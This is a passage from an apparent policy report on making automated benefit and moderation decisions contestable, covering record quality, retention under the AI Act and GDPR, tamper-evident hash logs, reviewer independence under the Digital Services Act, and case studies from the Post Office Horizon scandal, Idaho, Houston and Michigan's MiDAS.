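Brandes designed the questions for disputed labels and permissions, such as whether a company may publish an image, and two of the three worked examples involve human judgement. The questions suit routine refusals less well. If an applicant earns twice the limit and agrees that she does, nothing is in doubt, and a short entry is enough.

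Brandes also separates four properties of a record that are easy to confuse. A program can check the record's form, for example that the field for reasons isn't empty, but a reader has to judge whether the reasons are specific enough to use. The reader needs evidence from outside the record to find out whether the reasons are true, since a false record can look exactly like a true one. Whether the decision was right is a separate question. A record can be full and truthful even when the refusal it describes was wrong, and the woman needs such a record to challenge a wrong refusal.

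Brandes wrote three complete records of invented cases and made 164 copies, each with a single defect, to show how little a check of form can achieve. A standard validator, which compares a file with a list of required fields, rejected all 51 copies that lacked a required section. It accepted the other 113, each of which had an empty answer, lacked a detail needed for that kind of case or contradicted itself. Brandes chose how many copies to make of each kind, so the 31% rejection rate doesn't show what share of real defects validators catch. Three further checks, which Brandes had designed to catch the remaining defects, did so.

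The validator accepted a record in which all 19 fields that should answer the ten questions were blank. A record that falsely reported a split vote as unanimous also passed every check.

Brandes then applied the ten questions to a format that other people had designed. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to give reasons when they restrict a user's content or account, and the platforms send a version of each statement of reasons to a public database. The database's format has room for full answers about the material, who decided, the rule and the outcome. It has room for partial answers about what someone asserted and what the outcome does not establish. It has no place to record why the matter was unsettled, what the restriction depends on, whether anyone could repeat the decision or how to challenge it.

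In 25 real statements, each from a different platform, the free text touched on any of those four questions only twice. The format has a field for why the content broke the rule, but in 18 of the statements no free text explained this, or in 24 on a stricter reading. One platform filled the required field for the facts with "VIDE", French for "empty".

The sample is too small to rank platforms or estimate how often this happens. A language model graded the statements and Brandes checked the grades, but no second person graded them independently, and 23 of the statements came from one day. Brandes also examined only the public version of each statement. Users may have been told how to challenge a decision even where that version omits it, because the law requires platforms to include this information in the statement they send to the user.

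The agency's release check can reject a record with blank answers, but it can't detect a stock phrase used in place of a real reason. A housing adviser could read 50 randomly chosen records a month and try to draft an appeal from each. If she can't tell what to dispute in 20 of them, the reasons are inadequate even though every field is filled in.

### How long to keep it

Under Article 19 of the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. Article 26 places a similar duty on the organisation using the system. Both duties apply to benefits software from December 2027, or possibly from August 2030 for software that public authorities already use.

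Six months can be shorter than a dispute. Suppose the agency refuses the woman on 1 March, she asks for an internal review on the last of her 30 days, the review takes 120 days, and she needs another 60 to bring her case to the tribunal:

| Day | Date | Event |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 March | The agency refuses her claim |
| 30 | 31 March | She asks for an internal review |
| 150 | 29 July | The internal reviewer upholds the refusal |
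| 183 | 31 August | The agency deletes the log |
| 210 | 27 September | Her case reaches the tribunal |

She has met every deadline, but the log has been gone for 27 days. If the tribunal then takes 90 days to hear her case and the loser has 30 days to appeal, the agency needs the log for at least 330 days.

She can argue from the Act's wording that the agency deleted the log too soon. Logs must be kept for at least six months, and for a period appropriate to the system's purpose. A period that ends before a benefits appeal can begin seems inappropriate for software that decides benefits. But the duty covers only logs under the operator's control, which may not include those on a supplier's servers, and other laws can change the period.

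Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically, but Zhao (2026) observes in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that it does not specify which records would settle a particular claim. An agency could log when its software started, stopped and failed, and still have no record of why it refused the woman.

Tying deletion to the dispute is safer than deleting records after a fixed number of months. The deletion program should check whether the case is open and keep the record until the last possible appeal has ended. Refusals that nobody has appealed also need protection. If the tribunal finds a fault that affected other people, the agency has to search its old refusals to find them, and the finding may come a year after the first case began. Keeping unappealed refusals for two years would cover most such searches.

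The agency also needs to keep records of the applications it approved, at least for as long as it can demand the money back. Otherwise it could tell someone in 2029 that it had overpaid her in 2026, and neither of them could check what she had reported. The simplest rule is that the agency loses the right to reclaim a payment when it deletes the record of it.

Storage costs are a weak excuse for not keeping records. At 50 kilobytes each, the records of a year's 120,000 decisions take up 6 gigabytes, which is small enough to fit on a phone.

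The tribunal should also have a rule for missing records. If the agency can't produce a record it had a duty to keep, the tribunal could accept the applicant's account of any fact the record would have settled, unless other evidence contradicts it. Some applicants will win cases they would have lost had the record been available. But without such a rule, the loss of a damaging record helps the agency and hurts the applicant, who had no control over it.

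### When data-protection law requires deletion

An operator may object that data-protection law forbids keeping files this long. The GDPR allows operators to keep personal data in identifiable form only for as long as the purpose of using it requires, and people can ask them to erase data about them.

The conflict is smaller than it looks, because Article 17(3) of the GDPR excludes the right to erasure where the operator needs the data for a legal obligation or public task, or where someone needs it to bring or defend a legal claim. Suppose the woman's former partner asks the agency to erase his wages from her file. She was refused because of those wages, so she can't show what went wrong without them. The agency can probably turn down his request until her case is over. Article 18 also lets a person who needs data for a legal claim ask the operator to restrict it, which means keeping it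 but not using it for most other purposes.

To rely on these exceptions, the agency has to be able to say which challenge a record is for and when that challenge will no longer be possible, so it cannot keep everything forever in case somebody sues. It also has to protect the record in the meantime, because a store of 120,000 families' incomes would be useful to a fraud team, a debt collector or a thief. Once a decision is final for everyday purposes, the agency can move the record to a separate archive that only the applicant, the reviewer and a few named officials can open, and log every time someone opens it. It can also leave out information the decision did not use, such as a partner's bank statements when the software needs only a monthly wage total.

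### Making later changes visible

Brandes cites a survey by Chappidi and colleagues of 100 practitioners, some of whom described coworkers falsifying records. In one account, staff changed records in bulk before an audit and changed them back afterwards. Cryptography can make such changes visible, but it can't stop an administrator from making them.

The basic tool is a hash function, a calculation that turns a file of any size into a short string, its hash. Changing one character in the file produces a completely different hash. With a good modern hash function, nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same hash.

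The agency can use this to commit itself to a decision rule before any cases arrive. On 28 February it takes the file containing version 14 of the rule, adds a long random number, calculates the hash and publishes it. In September it gives the tribunal the file and the random number. The tribunal calculates the hash again, and if it matches the published one, the rule has not changed. The rule may be easy to guess, so without the random number anyone could calculate the hash of "income limit £24,000", then of "£24,100", and so on until one matched.

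An agency could cheat by publishing hashes of many rules and later revealing whichever one suited it. Each hash therefore needs a version number and a starting date, and only one version must be in force at a time for each kind of case.

Publishing a separate hash for each of 120,000 decisions would be clumsy. A Merkle tree, named after the computer scientist Ralph Merkle, combines them into one:

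1. The agency calculates the hash of each decision record.
2. It joins the hashes in pairs and calculates the hash of each pair, which leaves about 60,000.
3. It repeats this until one hash, the root, remains.
4. It publishes the root.

The agency proves that the woman's record is in the log by supplying the hash paired with hers at each level. She combines her own hash with the first, combines the result with the second, and so on, then checks that the final result matches the published root. For 120,000 records this takes at most 17 hashes, because doubling 1 seventeen times gives 131,072. Seventeen hashes of 32 bytes each total 544 bytes, which would fit in a square barcode sent with her refusal.

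If an official edits her recorded income in July, her record's hash changes, and so does every hash above it, including the root. The agency can add new decisions each night and publish a new root, along with a short proof that the new log still contains all the old entries unchanged. Certificate Transparency already uses append-only logs to help secure web browsing. Its public logs list the certificates that browsers use to verify websites, so a site's owner can discover a certificate that someone issued without permission.

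The protection depends on who holds the old roots. If only the agency has them, it can edit a record, recalculate the tree and present the new root as the original. It could also show one root to the tribunal and another to applicants. Sending every root to the tribunal and several advice centres the night it is made prevents both, and costs almost nothing.

A mismatch shows that something has changed, but not what the original record contained. Recovering it requires a copy of the record itself, held outside the agency. The applicant should receive the full record with her refusal letter. Many applicants will lose their copies, so an outside archive should also hold an encrypted copy, and the tribunal should hold the key.

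An agency can keep an append-only log and still respect the right to erasure if it keeps personal data out of the log. The log holds only hashes, and the records sit in an ordinary database that the agency can delete from. A hash of personal data can still identify someone, because anyone with the hash could calculate hashes for every likely name and income until one matched. Each record therefore needs its own random number, as the decision rule did. Once the agency deletes the record, the random number and any outside copies, nobody can use the hash left in the log to identify the applicant.

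### Proving that the same rule applied to everyone

Operators sometimes have a good reason to keep a rule secret. If a tax office published exactly how it selects returns for audit, people could adjust their returns to avoid being audited. In *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), the computer scientist Joshua Kroll and colleagues showed how an operator could prove that it had followed its rule without publishing it. They argued that publishing source code is often undesirable and doesn't by itself show that the operator used that code in a particular case.

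Their method adds zero-knowledge proofs to commitments. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone check that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The operator commits to its rule in advance, and then to the data and the outcome in each case. With each outcome it publishes a proof that the committed rule, applied to the committed data, gives that outcome. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the rule. Because every proof refers to the same commitment, people can also tell that the operator used the same rule in every case. A court can still order the operator to reveal the rule.

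In 2017 this was practical only for fairly simple programs. In 2024, Sun, Li and Zhang reported in *zkLLM* that they could prove a calculation by a language model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. At 15 minutes each, proofs for the agency's 120,000 yearly decisions would take 30,000 hours, or most of a year on four machines like theirs. An income formula is far smaller than a language model and would take much less time to prove.

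The proof covers only what the operator committed to. If the agency commits to a household file that wrongly includes the partner, it can still prove that it applied the rule to that file. A discriminatory rule also passes if the operator applies it to everyone. The woman would learn that the agency had followed its rule but not what the rule was, so she would have no known standard to argue from. A proof may also not satisfy the French ban on deciding solely by an algorithm whose workings have to stay secret. A benefits agency should publish its rules and use this method only for the few it can justify hiding, such as fraud checks.

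### Records that the operator does not write

A log can be intact and still be incomplete. If the software crashes after sending 40 refusal letters but before recording them, every hash in the log will still match, because hashes can only reveal changes to entries that were recorded.

Zhao works through a similar problem with an invented law firm whose AI agent sends documents by email. The firm claims that a person approves every external email. The agent's log shows that a user clicked to confirm one of them, and the mail gateway shows that it went out. But the separate server that issues approvals has no record of approval for it. If the server's log is complete, that email disproves the claim. For another email, the server's log for the relevant hour has been lost, so nobody can tell whether a person approved it. Proving the claim is much harder, because it takes evidence that the records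 cover every external email and that a person approved each one.

The agency can compare its log with records that other organisations make for their own reasons. The printing company knows how many refusal letters it posted, and the bank knows whom the agency paid. If the printer counted 2,000 letters in March and the log contains 1,960 refusals, 40 people received refusals that aren't in the log. The agency also has to check for refusals in the log that have no matching letter, since those applicants may never have heard about the decision.

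Outside records also help test claims about human review. Suppose the agency says an official considers each refusal before it goes out. Its decision log will show a signature, but the building's door records might show that the official was away that day. But even complete records can't show what an official understood when she signed.

### When the accuser controls the record

The British Post Office's prosecutions of sub-postmasters, who run local branches as independent businesses, show how badly this can go. From 1999 sub-postmasters had to keep their accounts on Horizon, software supplied by the technology company Fujitsu. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office demanded the money from the sub-postmaster. Between 1999 and 2015 it also prosecuted more than 700 people for offences such as theft and false accounting.

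A change in the law made those prosecutions easier. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, anyone relying on a computer record in a criminal trial had to show that the computer had been working properly. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, considered this burdensome, and Parliament repealed the section with effect from 2000. Courts have since presumed that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence otherwise.

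A sub-postmaster who suspected a fault therefore had to produce evidence of it, but that evidence was in error logs and detailed transaction data held by the Post Office and Fujitsu. The Post Office often prosecuted without obtaining the detailed data, and did not disclose what it knew about faults.

In 2019 the High Court found that Horizon had contained bugs that could cause false shortfalls. It also found that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts remotely without the sub-postmaster's knowledge, which the Post Office had denied. In *Hamilton v Post Office* (2021), the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions and said that the Post Office had in effect reversed the burden of proof by treating a shortfall on an unreliable system as a real loss and leaving the accused to disprove it. Parliament quashed hundreds more convictions by statute in 2024.

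A Merkle log would have helped these people only a little. It could have exposed later changes to an entry. But where a bug created a false shortfall, the log would have preserved the false figure, and a prosecutor could have presented the intact hashes as proof that the figure was right.

The presumption about computers has been slower to change than the convictions. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on how to reform it. The ministry wanted any new test to exclude routine material such as text messages and photographs, which would avoid some of the difficulties that led to the repeal of section 69. The consultation closed that April, and ministers were still considering the responses months later. The presumption remains in force until Parliament or a higher court replaces it.

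Some presumption that computers work is reasonable, because few trials could go ahead if someone had to prove that every phone and till was working. The lawyer Paul Marshall and colleagues suggested a compromise to the ministry in 2020. The party relying on a computer record would first disclose the system's known faults, error logs, changes and security checks. That party would have to prove that the system was reliable only if those documents gave grounds for doubt.

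The housing agency could adopt this for its own disputes, especially when it claims someone was overpaid. It would list the faults it knew about in the software during the relevant months, every change to the software, and everyone who could alter the applicant's file. It should already have most of this in its inventory and version records, so the list would take little extra work. If the list showed that the software had misread household changes that spring, the agency would have to prove the debt without relying on the software's figure.

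## Giving the reviewer independence, access and power to correct

A complete decision record helps a refused applicant only if someone independent reads it, understands it and can act on it. In Idaho, disabled adults who thought the state had set their care budgets too low could go to a hearing officer, but the officer had no authority to change a budget.

### Who appoints, pays for and can abolish the reviewer

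An internal reviewer at the housing-benefit agency can correct a routine mistake quickly, but the agency's managers decide her pay, her workload and whether her post exists next year. A tribunal's judges don't depend on the agency in this way, although a ministry may still control their budget.

Two arrangements from social media fall in between. The EU's Digital Services Act (Council of the EU, 2022) requires platforms to let users complain to them free of charge for at least six months after a decision. Article 21 also lets users take the dispute to a private body certified by a national regulator. To be certified, the body must be independent of platforms and users, including financially, and must not link its members' pay to how disputes are decided. The certificate lasts up to five years, and the regulator must revoke it if the body stops meeting the conditions.

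The user chooses the dispute settlement body and pays little or nothing. The platform pays the body's fees if the user wins, and can't recover them from her if she loses, unless she acted in bad faith. The platform therefore can't pick a body that favours it, but the bodies have a reason to please users, whose cases bring in their income. CCIA Europe's *DSA Recommendations on out of court dispute settlement bodies* (2024) points out that the Act requires "necessary" expertise without defining it, so national regulators may set different standards. CCIA Europe represents technology companies, which would rather face fewer of these bodies, but the complaint is reasonable because a body certified by a lenient regulator can hear users from anywhere in the EU.

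Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, created the Oversight Board to review its decisions on posts. Under the charter, the Board's rulings on individual posts bind Meta unless following them would break the law. Amending the charter requires the agreement of Meta, a majority of the Board and a majority of the trustees who manage the Board's money. Meta therefore can't cut the Board's powers on its own, but it can veto any extension of them.

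The Board's funding is less secure than its charter. Its co-chair Paolo Carozza announced in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding* that Meta had secured the Board's operations through 2028. The money goes into an irrevocable trust, so Meta can't take back what it has paid, but the trust doesn't guarantee future payments. Reuters' *Meta commits extra funding to oversight board until 2028* (2026) reports that Meta promised in 2024 to pay at least $30 million a year for three years, and that the Board didn't disclose the new amount. Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board*, which relies on unnamed sources, reports that Meta cut the funding significantly in 2026, signalled more cuts for the next two years and told members it might stop paying after 2028. The Board has continued to criticise Meta's policies, so the pressure may not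 have changed its rulings, but its members now know that their work depends on whether Meta keeps funding it, which Meta has yet to decide.

| Reviewer | Who appoints it | Who pays | Who can end it or narrow its powers | Does its ruling bind the operator? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Internal reviewer | The operator | The operator | The operator | Only if the operator's rules say so |
| Public tribunal | Usually a ministry or an appointments commission | Taxpayers | The legislature, or a minister with power from it | Yes |
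| Article 21 body | Its founders, subject to a regulator's certificate | Mainly the platforms, case by case | The regulator, for that body; EU legislators, for all of them | No |
| Oversight Board | Its trustees, after Meta helped choose the first members | Meta, through a trust | Meta, by ending the funding; the charter needs three consents | Yes for single posts, no for policy |

For housing benefit, a tribunal is the safest of the four, but its budget needs protection too. If the law gave it £25 for every refusal the agency issued, 24,000 refusals a year would bring in £600,000, and if refusals rose suddenly, the added funding would pay for the extra hearings. Appointing members for one fixed term would also help, because they would not have to worry about being reappointed.

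Whoever runs the tribunal's computers can also undermine its independence. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for legal infrastructure for AI systems, considers disputes that a shared software platform decides. If one of the parties runs the platform, the proposal treats this as a departure from neutrality that requires the other party's agreement and a justification. The tribunal should therefore keep its case files on servers that the agency's database administrator can't access.

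### Secret formulas in Idaho and Houston

Idaho's health department sets a yearly care budget for each of about 3,600 adults with developmental disabilities. An assessor records a person's needs on a form, and software calculates the budget from the answers. For one woman, the software started at $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age, added $8,881.87 for her living situation, then adjusted for her other answers. When the state cut budgets in 2011, people asked how it had calculated them. In an interview with the ACLU, the civil liberties group that represented them, a speaker recalled that the state had called the formula a trade secret. They sued in January 2012, and within weeks the judge ordered the state to disclose the formula.

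The formula was based on very poor data. The US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) reports that the department's statistical software could use only 733 of the 3,512 people's records it started with. One discarded record gave a person a budget of $24 million. Department staff estimated that the formula gave 10% to 15% of people too little, but the department had never checked the actual number. A reviewer who couldn't see the formula could have confirmed that the assessor ticked the right boxes, but couldn't have found these problems.

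The court's *Partial Declaratory Judgment* (2016) gave participants the right to inspect and copy the department's past, present and future methods for setting budgets. Past methods matter because an appeal often concerns a budget from an earlier year.

The state then planned to switch to a commercial assessment tool whose publisher refused to let participants see its manual "under any circumstances". The US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2023) notes that the publisher was selling the same manual on its website. The participants' lawyers asked only that anyone whose budget had fallen could see it on request, after the assessment, and after signing a copyright notice. According to the ACLU of Idaho, the judge ruled that withholding the manual unconditionally, even during appeals, "defies logic and is antithetical to principles of due process". The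 state had to allow access or find another tool. ACLU of Idaho's *Medicaid holds online update on assessment tool* (2025) adds that the state asked the court to reconsider and lost.

Winning access hasn't yet given Idaho a fair system. ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong*, last updated in November 2025, reports that the state had still not put one in place almost 14 years after the case began. During that time, an injunction protected people by restoring their old budgets and barring cuts without proper notice. Willamette Law Online's *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2015) describes the appeal ruling that upheld the injunction's extension to everyone in the programme.

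Teachers in Houston had the same problem with a private supplier. To help decide which teachers to dismiss, their school district used scores that the software company SAS calculated from pupils' test results. SAS kept its method secret, and the district didn't check the scores. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal judge held that the teachers' due process claim could go to trial because they had no meaningful way to verify their scores. He thought that if the method had to stay secret, the proper remedy was for the district to stop using it for such decisions, not for SAS to disclose it. The parties settled later that year, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers on the basis of scores they couldn't verify.

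The teachers' case settled before any court finally decided their claim. But under the judge's approach, the operator bears the consequences of secrecy and can avoid them by buying different software. An agency should agree on access before it signs a contract. In Idaho, the two sides were still arguing about the manual when the publisher gave notice that it would not renew its contract, and by then the state had planned its new budget system around the tool.

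### Who decides whether a secret is worth protecting

Some secrets deserve protection, but the operator should not decide which ones. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025), the case of the customer refused a €10-a-month phone contract, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that an operator claiming a trade secret must give the information to the data-protection authority or a court. That body weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the customer may see. Austrian law had generally excluded access that would reveal a business secret, but the judges held that a member state can't settle the balance in advance for every case.

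A customer may still never see the formula, so she depends on officials who may not understand it well. Enforcement can also fail. In 2019 an Austrian court found that the company owed her a better explanation. The company told her nothing more, yet the city authority responsible for enforcing the ruling refused to enforce it.

If the housing agency keeps a fraud check secret, the tribunal could read the rule in private and appoint an expert to test it. The Idaho participants asked for a kind of access between secrecy and full publication, where the person sees the relevant pages but agrees not to copy them for other purposes.

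A right of access also needs a consequence for operators who ignore it. Appeals Centre Europe, a certified Article 21 body, made 10,285 decisions on social media disputes in the year to March 2026, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). In 7,378 of them, or 72%, the platform hadn't sent the content at issue, so the centre decided for the user by default. These decisions had little consequence for the platforms, because they aren't binding. The centre could properly review fewer than 150 of the more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspended accounts.

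The platforms have given reasons for withholding content. In reply to an earlier report, YouTube said the centre lacked adequate privacy safeguards, as quoted in The Sun (Malaysia)'s *YouTube criticised for poor cooperation in EU content dispute cases*. YouTube has since signed a data-sharing agreement and begun sending content. But the difficulty extends beyond one company or one centre. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reviewed 2025 data from several of these bodies and also found that platform participation and information-sharing limited what the bodies could achieve.

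A housing tribunal can do better because it can order payment. If the agency hasn't sent the file within 14 days, the tribunal could make it pay the applicant's rent until the file arrives.

### Whether human reviewers catch the software's mistakes

Experiments give some reason to doubt that a person will notice when software is wrong. In a study that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre published in 2025, 1,400 recruitment and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from software. Some received advice from a program that discriminated, and others from one designed to be fair. Both groups were equally likely to follow the advice. In interviews, participants tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

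Training may not solve the problem. Also in 2025, Qazi and colleagues gave six written cases to 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI. The doctors could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. For half of them, the suggestions contained deliberate errors in three cases. Those doctors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the others.

People may defer to advice whether it comes from software or from another person. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with 1,345 civil servants. Participants followed a prediction from an algorithm no more readily than the same prediction from a human expert.

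People at work sometimes do better. At a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a technical fault made software show staff some wrong risk scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova reported in 2020 that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. Staff had also heard the call and could look up the family's history, so they had other information to check the score against.

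An appeal is more like the hotline than the laboratory, because the applicant tells the reviewer where to look. In Idaho, staff raised 62% of the budgets they reconsidered by hand, before the department abolished that step. Pingen (2026), in *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*, reports that platforms in the EU overturned about 30% of the 165 million decisions that users contested through internal complaints. Reviewers do reverse decisions when someone objects, but neither figure measures how many mistakes reviewers missed.

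The agency can make deference less likely by having the reviewer read the objection and the evidence, and write down a provisional answer, before she sees the software's result. In an experiment with 199 people, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found that such measures reduced reliance on wrong advice, although participants liked them less than simpler designs. The reviewer also needs time. At two hours each, 1,440 appeals take 2,880 hours, which is the work of slightly under two full-time posts.

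Affected people seem to want much the same things. In *What's the Appeal?* (2022), Lyons and colleagues asked people to choose between review processes that differed in who reviewed the decision, how, and how quickly. People preferred a human reviewer, a chance to take part and a prompt answer. They thought such a process was most likely to lead to a full understanding of their situation. But when Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios (2020) tested several appeal designs for a suspended Facebook account, participants rated none of them as fairer or more accountable than having no appeal.

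### Appeals that software decides

A second program could read an appeal in seconds and without tiring, which is attractive when applicants are waiting for rent money. But it is less likely to catch the first program's mistakes if the two tend to make the same ones.

Suppose the agency has wrongly refused 100 people, and the reviewing program gets 10% of cases wrong. If its errors are independent of the first program's, it will uphold about 10 of the 100 wrong refusals. If the reviewing program is the same model reading the same file, it could uphold nearly all of them, and its overall error rate would still be 10%.

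A second program bought from a different supplier can still make the same mistakes as the first. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The larger and more accurate models made similar errors even when different companies had built them. Models from the same company had more errors in common, and a supplier reviewing its own product also has a commercial reason not to find a fault that affects all its customers.

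Article 20(6) of the Digital Services Act requires qualified staff to supervise a platform's decisions on complaints, and forbids the platform from leaving those decisions to software alone. French law similarly bars a public authority from deciding an appeal by algorithm alone. The EU wording seems to require some human contribution to each decision but doesn't specify how much, which leaves room for minimal supervision, such as one employee approving a long list of results. The EU rule covers only the platforms' own complaint systems, and Article 21 contains no similar rule for the outside bodies.

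An industry of this size could afford to have people read all 165 million complaints, although platforms may object that there are too many. At one minute each, the reading would take 2.75 million hours, or a year's work for roughly 1,700 people. That would be expensive, and a difficult case would need more than a minute.

The housing agency receives only 1,440 appeals a year, so it can't claim to have too many for people to review. It could still let software correct obvious errors, such as a wrongly added income total, so that those applicants get paid sooner. A person should decide every appeal that the software doesn't grant, without seeing a recommendation to reject it.

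### Correcting the rule as well as the result

Suppose a fault in the agency's software wrongly refuses 500 people a year. At the usual rate, 30 of them appeal. Even if all 30 win, a reviewer who can only reverse individual refusals leaves 470 people without money they are entitled to, and the software wrongly refuses another 500 the next year. After three years, 90 people have been paid and 1,410 have not. The fault is also hard to notice, because those 30 cases make up only about 5% of the 576 refusals reversed each year.

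Idaho's hearing officers couldn't reliably correct even a single result. An officer who disagreed with a decision could only send it back to the manager who had made it, and the losing side could then appeal to the head of the department. In Houston, individual correction was difficult because the supplier, SAS, calculated all the teachers' scores together. Correcting the data for one teacher meant paying to run the whole analysis again, which could change everyone else's score. Before buying software, an agency should ask whether it can correct a single case, since a tribunal's order to do so is of little use if the system can't carry it out.

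Article 21 bodies have neither power. Appeals Centre Europe rules only on the individual dispute and leaves general observations about policy out of its decisions. It reviewed the content in more than 1,000 disputes about hateful posts sent by three campaign groups, and disagreed with the platform in 68% of them. It knows of only a handful of these cases in which the platform implemented its decision. Coimisiún na Meán also reminds users, in *Second Out-of-Court Dispute Settlement Body in Ireland certified* (2026), that these decisions are not binding. The Act requires platforms to publish the share of decisions they implement, which may eventually embarrass some of them into implementing more.

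The Oversight Board can recommend changes to Meta's policies. According to MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028*, the Board made more than 300 recommendations between 2020 and 2025, and Meta implemented about 75% of them. That is a better record than a sceptic might expect, but the figure gives a clearer help page the same weight as a major policy change. Meta also decided which recommendations not to implement.

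The housing tribunal should be able to suspend a faulty rule and give the agency a deadline to replace it, rather than only recommend changes. In the meantime, officials could decide the affected cases by hand or go back to the previous version. The tribunal shouldn't write the new rule, because it has seen the problem only through a few appeals and doesn't have to fund benefits. The agency would then reopen old refusals made under the faulty rule, as it should after any ruling that affects other people.

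### Who controls the reviewer's jurisdiction, and what independence costs

A reviewer with all these powers still cannot correct a case that never reaches her. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, argues that the company providing an AI system should not have discretion over which cases the reviewer can hear, that the reviewer must have guaranteed access to the record, and that there must be a visible route from rulings to remedies and policy changes. Without these safeguards, people learn that the appeal process is only for show.

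Disputes under the Digital Services Act show why the first condition matters. YouTube maintains that the Act doesn't cover comments, and Appeals Centre Europe disagrees. Some platforms have also claimed that Article 21 doesn't cover account suspensions for repeatedly sharing forbidden content. If platforms can settle these disputes themselves, they decide which of their own decisions can be reviewed. The Act also requires platforms, after a warning, to stop handling complaints for a reasonable time from people who often submit manifestly unfounded ones, and the platform judges who those people are. At the housing agency, the tribunal should decide both which decisions can be reviewed and whose complaints can be suspended.

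Abiri argues from legitimacy, meaning people's belief that those with power over them hold it rightfully. This explains why people may resist even an accurate system, but their belief doesn't reliably show whether appeals work. Abiri cites survey research in China by Fu, Xu and Zhang, who found that legal form alone, without independent courts, made people view even online censorship as more legitimate. An operator could therefore gain acceptance with an impressive procedure that rarely corrects anything. The better reason for Abiri's conditions is that a reviewer who can't choose her cases or see the evidence will miss errors, even if the public trusts her.

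Independent review costs money. If a tribunal hearing costs £400, hearing all 1,440 appeals costs £576,000 a year, or £4.80 for each of the agency's 120,000 decisions. That seems affordable for a system that controls people's rent. A lender making 300 decisions a year couldn't maintain its own tribunal, but it could share an industry ombudsman with other lenders. Abiri would let a company start with an internal appeal unit separate from the rest of the business, as long as people can then appeal to an outside body.

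Delay is harder to justify to an applicant. Appeals Centre Europe takes 65 days on average, and many people would lose their homes in that time. The agency can save time and money by checking its own decision while the applicant waits for the tribunal. She joins the tribunal's queue as soon as she appeals, and the agency has 14 days to concede. If it concedes 250 clear mistakes, the applicants affected are paid within two weeks, the tribunal saves £100,000, and nobody else has to wait longer.

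Paying every appellant's rent until the hearing would remove most of the remaining harm, but it would be expensive. If 60% of appellants lose, 864 people a year would receive money they weren't entitled to. At £500 a month for two months, that comes to £864,000, more than the hearings cost, and the agency would recover little of it from people on low incomes. The agency could more reasonably pay only those who face eviction before their hearing and those whose hearing is late because the agency hasn't sent the file.

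## Testing whether people can still challenge decisions after a change

In May 2015 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency took Teddy Broe's tax refunds towards a debt of more than $8,000, which it later accepted he didn't owe. State law gave him five stages of appeal. But the agency had sent its notices to an online account he no longer used because his benefits had ended, and he missed the 30-day deadline to protest.

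Checking only the agency's appeal rules would not have revealed this, because the rules were intact. An operator also has to test whether people can use those rules to appeal, and repeat the test whenever it changes its software, letters or appeal form.

### Michigan's automated fraud findings

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, began deciding fraud cases in October 2013. FindLaw's *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, the text of a federal appeal ruling from 2023, and an earlier ruling of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan describe the steps:

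1. MiDAS compared each person's benefits with the pay that employers reported for the quarter. If an employer hadn't itemised the pay by week, MiDAS spread it evenly over 13 weeks, much as Robodebt averaged annual income.
2. If pay and benefits seemed to overlap, MiDAS flagged possible fraud and sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire.
3. If the claimant didn't reply, or chose certain answers, MiDAS recorded a finding of fraud.
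4. It sent a notice that gave the claimant 30 days to protest.
5. After 30 days the finding became final. The claimant owed the money back with penalties, and the agency could take it from wages or tax refunds.

MiDAS treated an unanswered questionnaire as fraud, so the process depended on people receiving it. Many had stopped claiming benefits long before it was sent. InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless* reports that MiDAS looked back six years, to claims from as early as 2007. In the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), claimants alleged that the agency sent the questionnaires only to their online accounts, with no letter or email to alert them, and that the questionnaires didn't explain why the agency suspected them.

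Appealing on time didn't necessarily help. Grant Bauserman protested within the deadline when the agency demanded $19,910 in December 2014. The state's hearings office sent his case back to the agency, which took his tax refund in June 2015 and didn't accept until September that he had done nothing wrong. The backlog of appeals peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment* says that people who phoned the collections unit about an appeal had to hang up and dial another number, because agency policy barred transfers between its toll-free lines.

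Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants* (2024) reports that the state later acknowledged that no human had double-checked the computer's conclusions. It also reports that officials reviewed more than 20,000 fraud claims and found that 93% were wrong. MiDAS had produced about 50,000 findings by then. Applying the 93% rate to all of them would give 46,500 false accusations, but the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) puts the number of people wrongly accused at about 40,000. MiDAS often accused people without having all the information it needed because of a fault in importing data, according to Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*.

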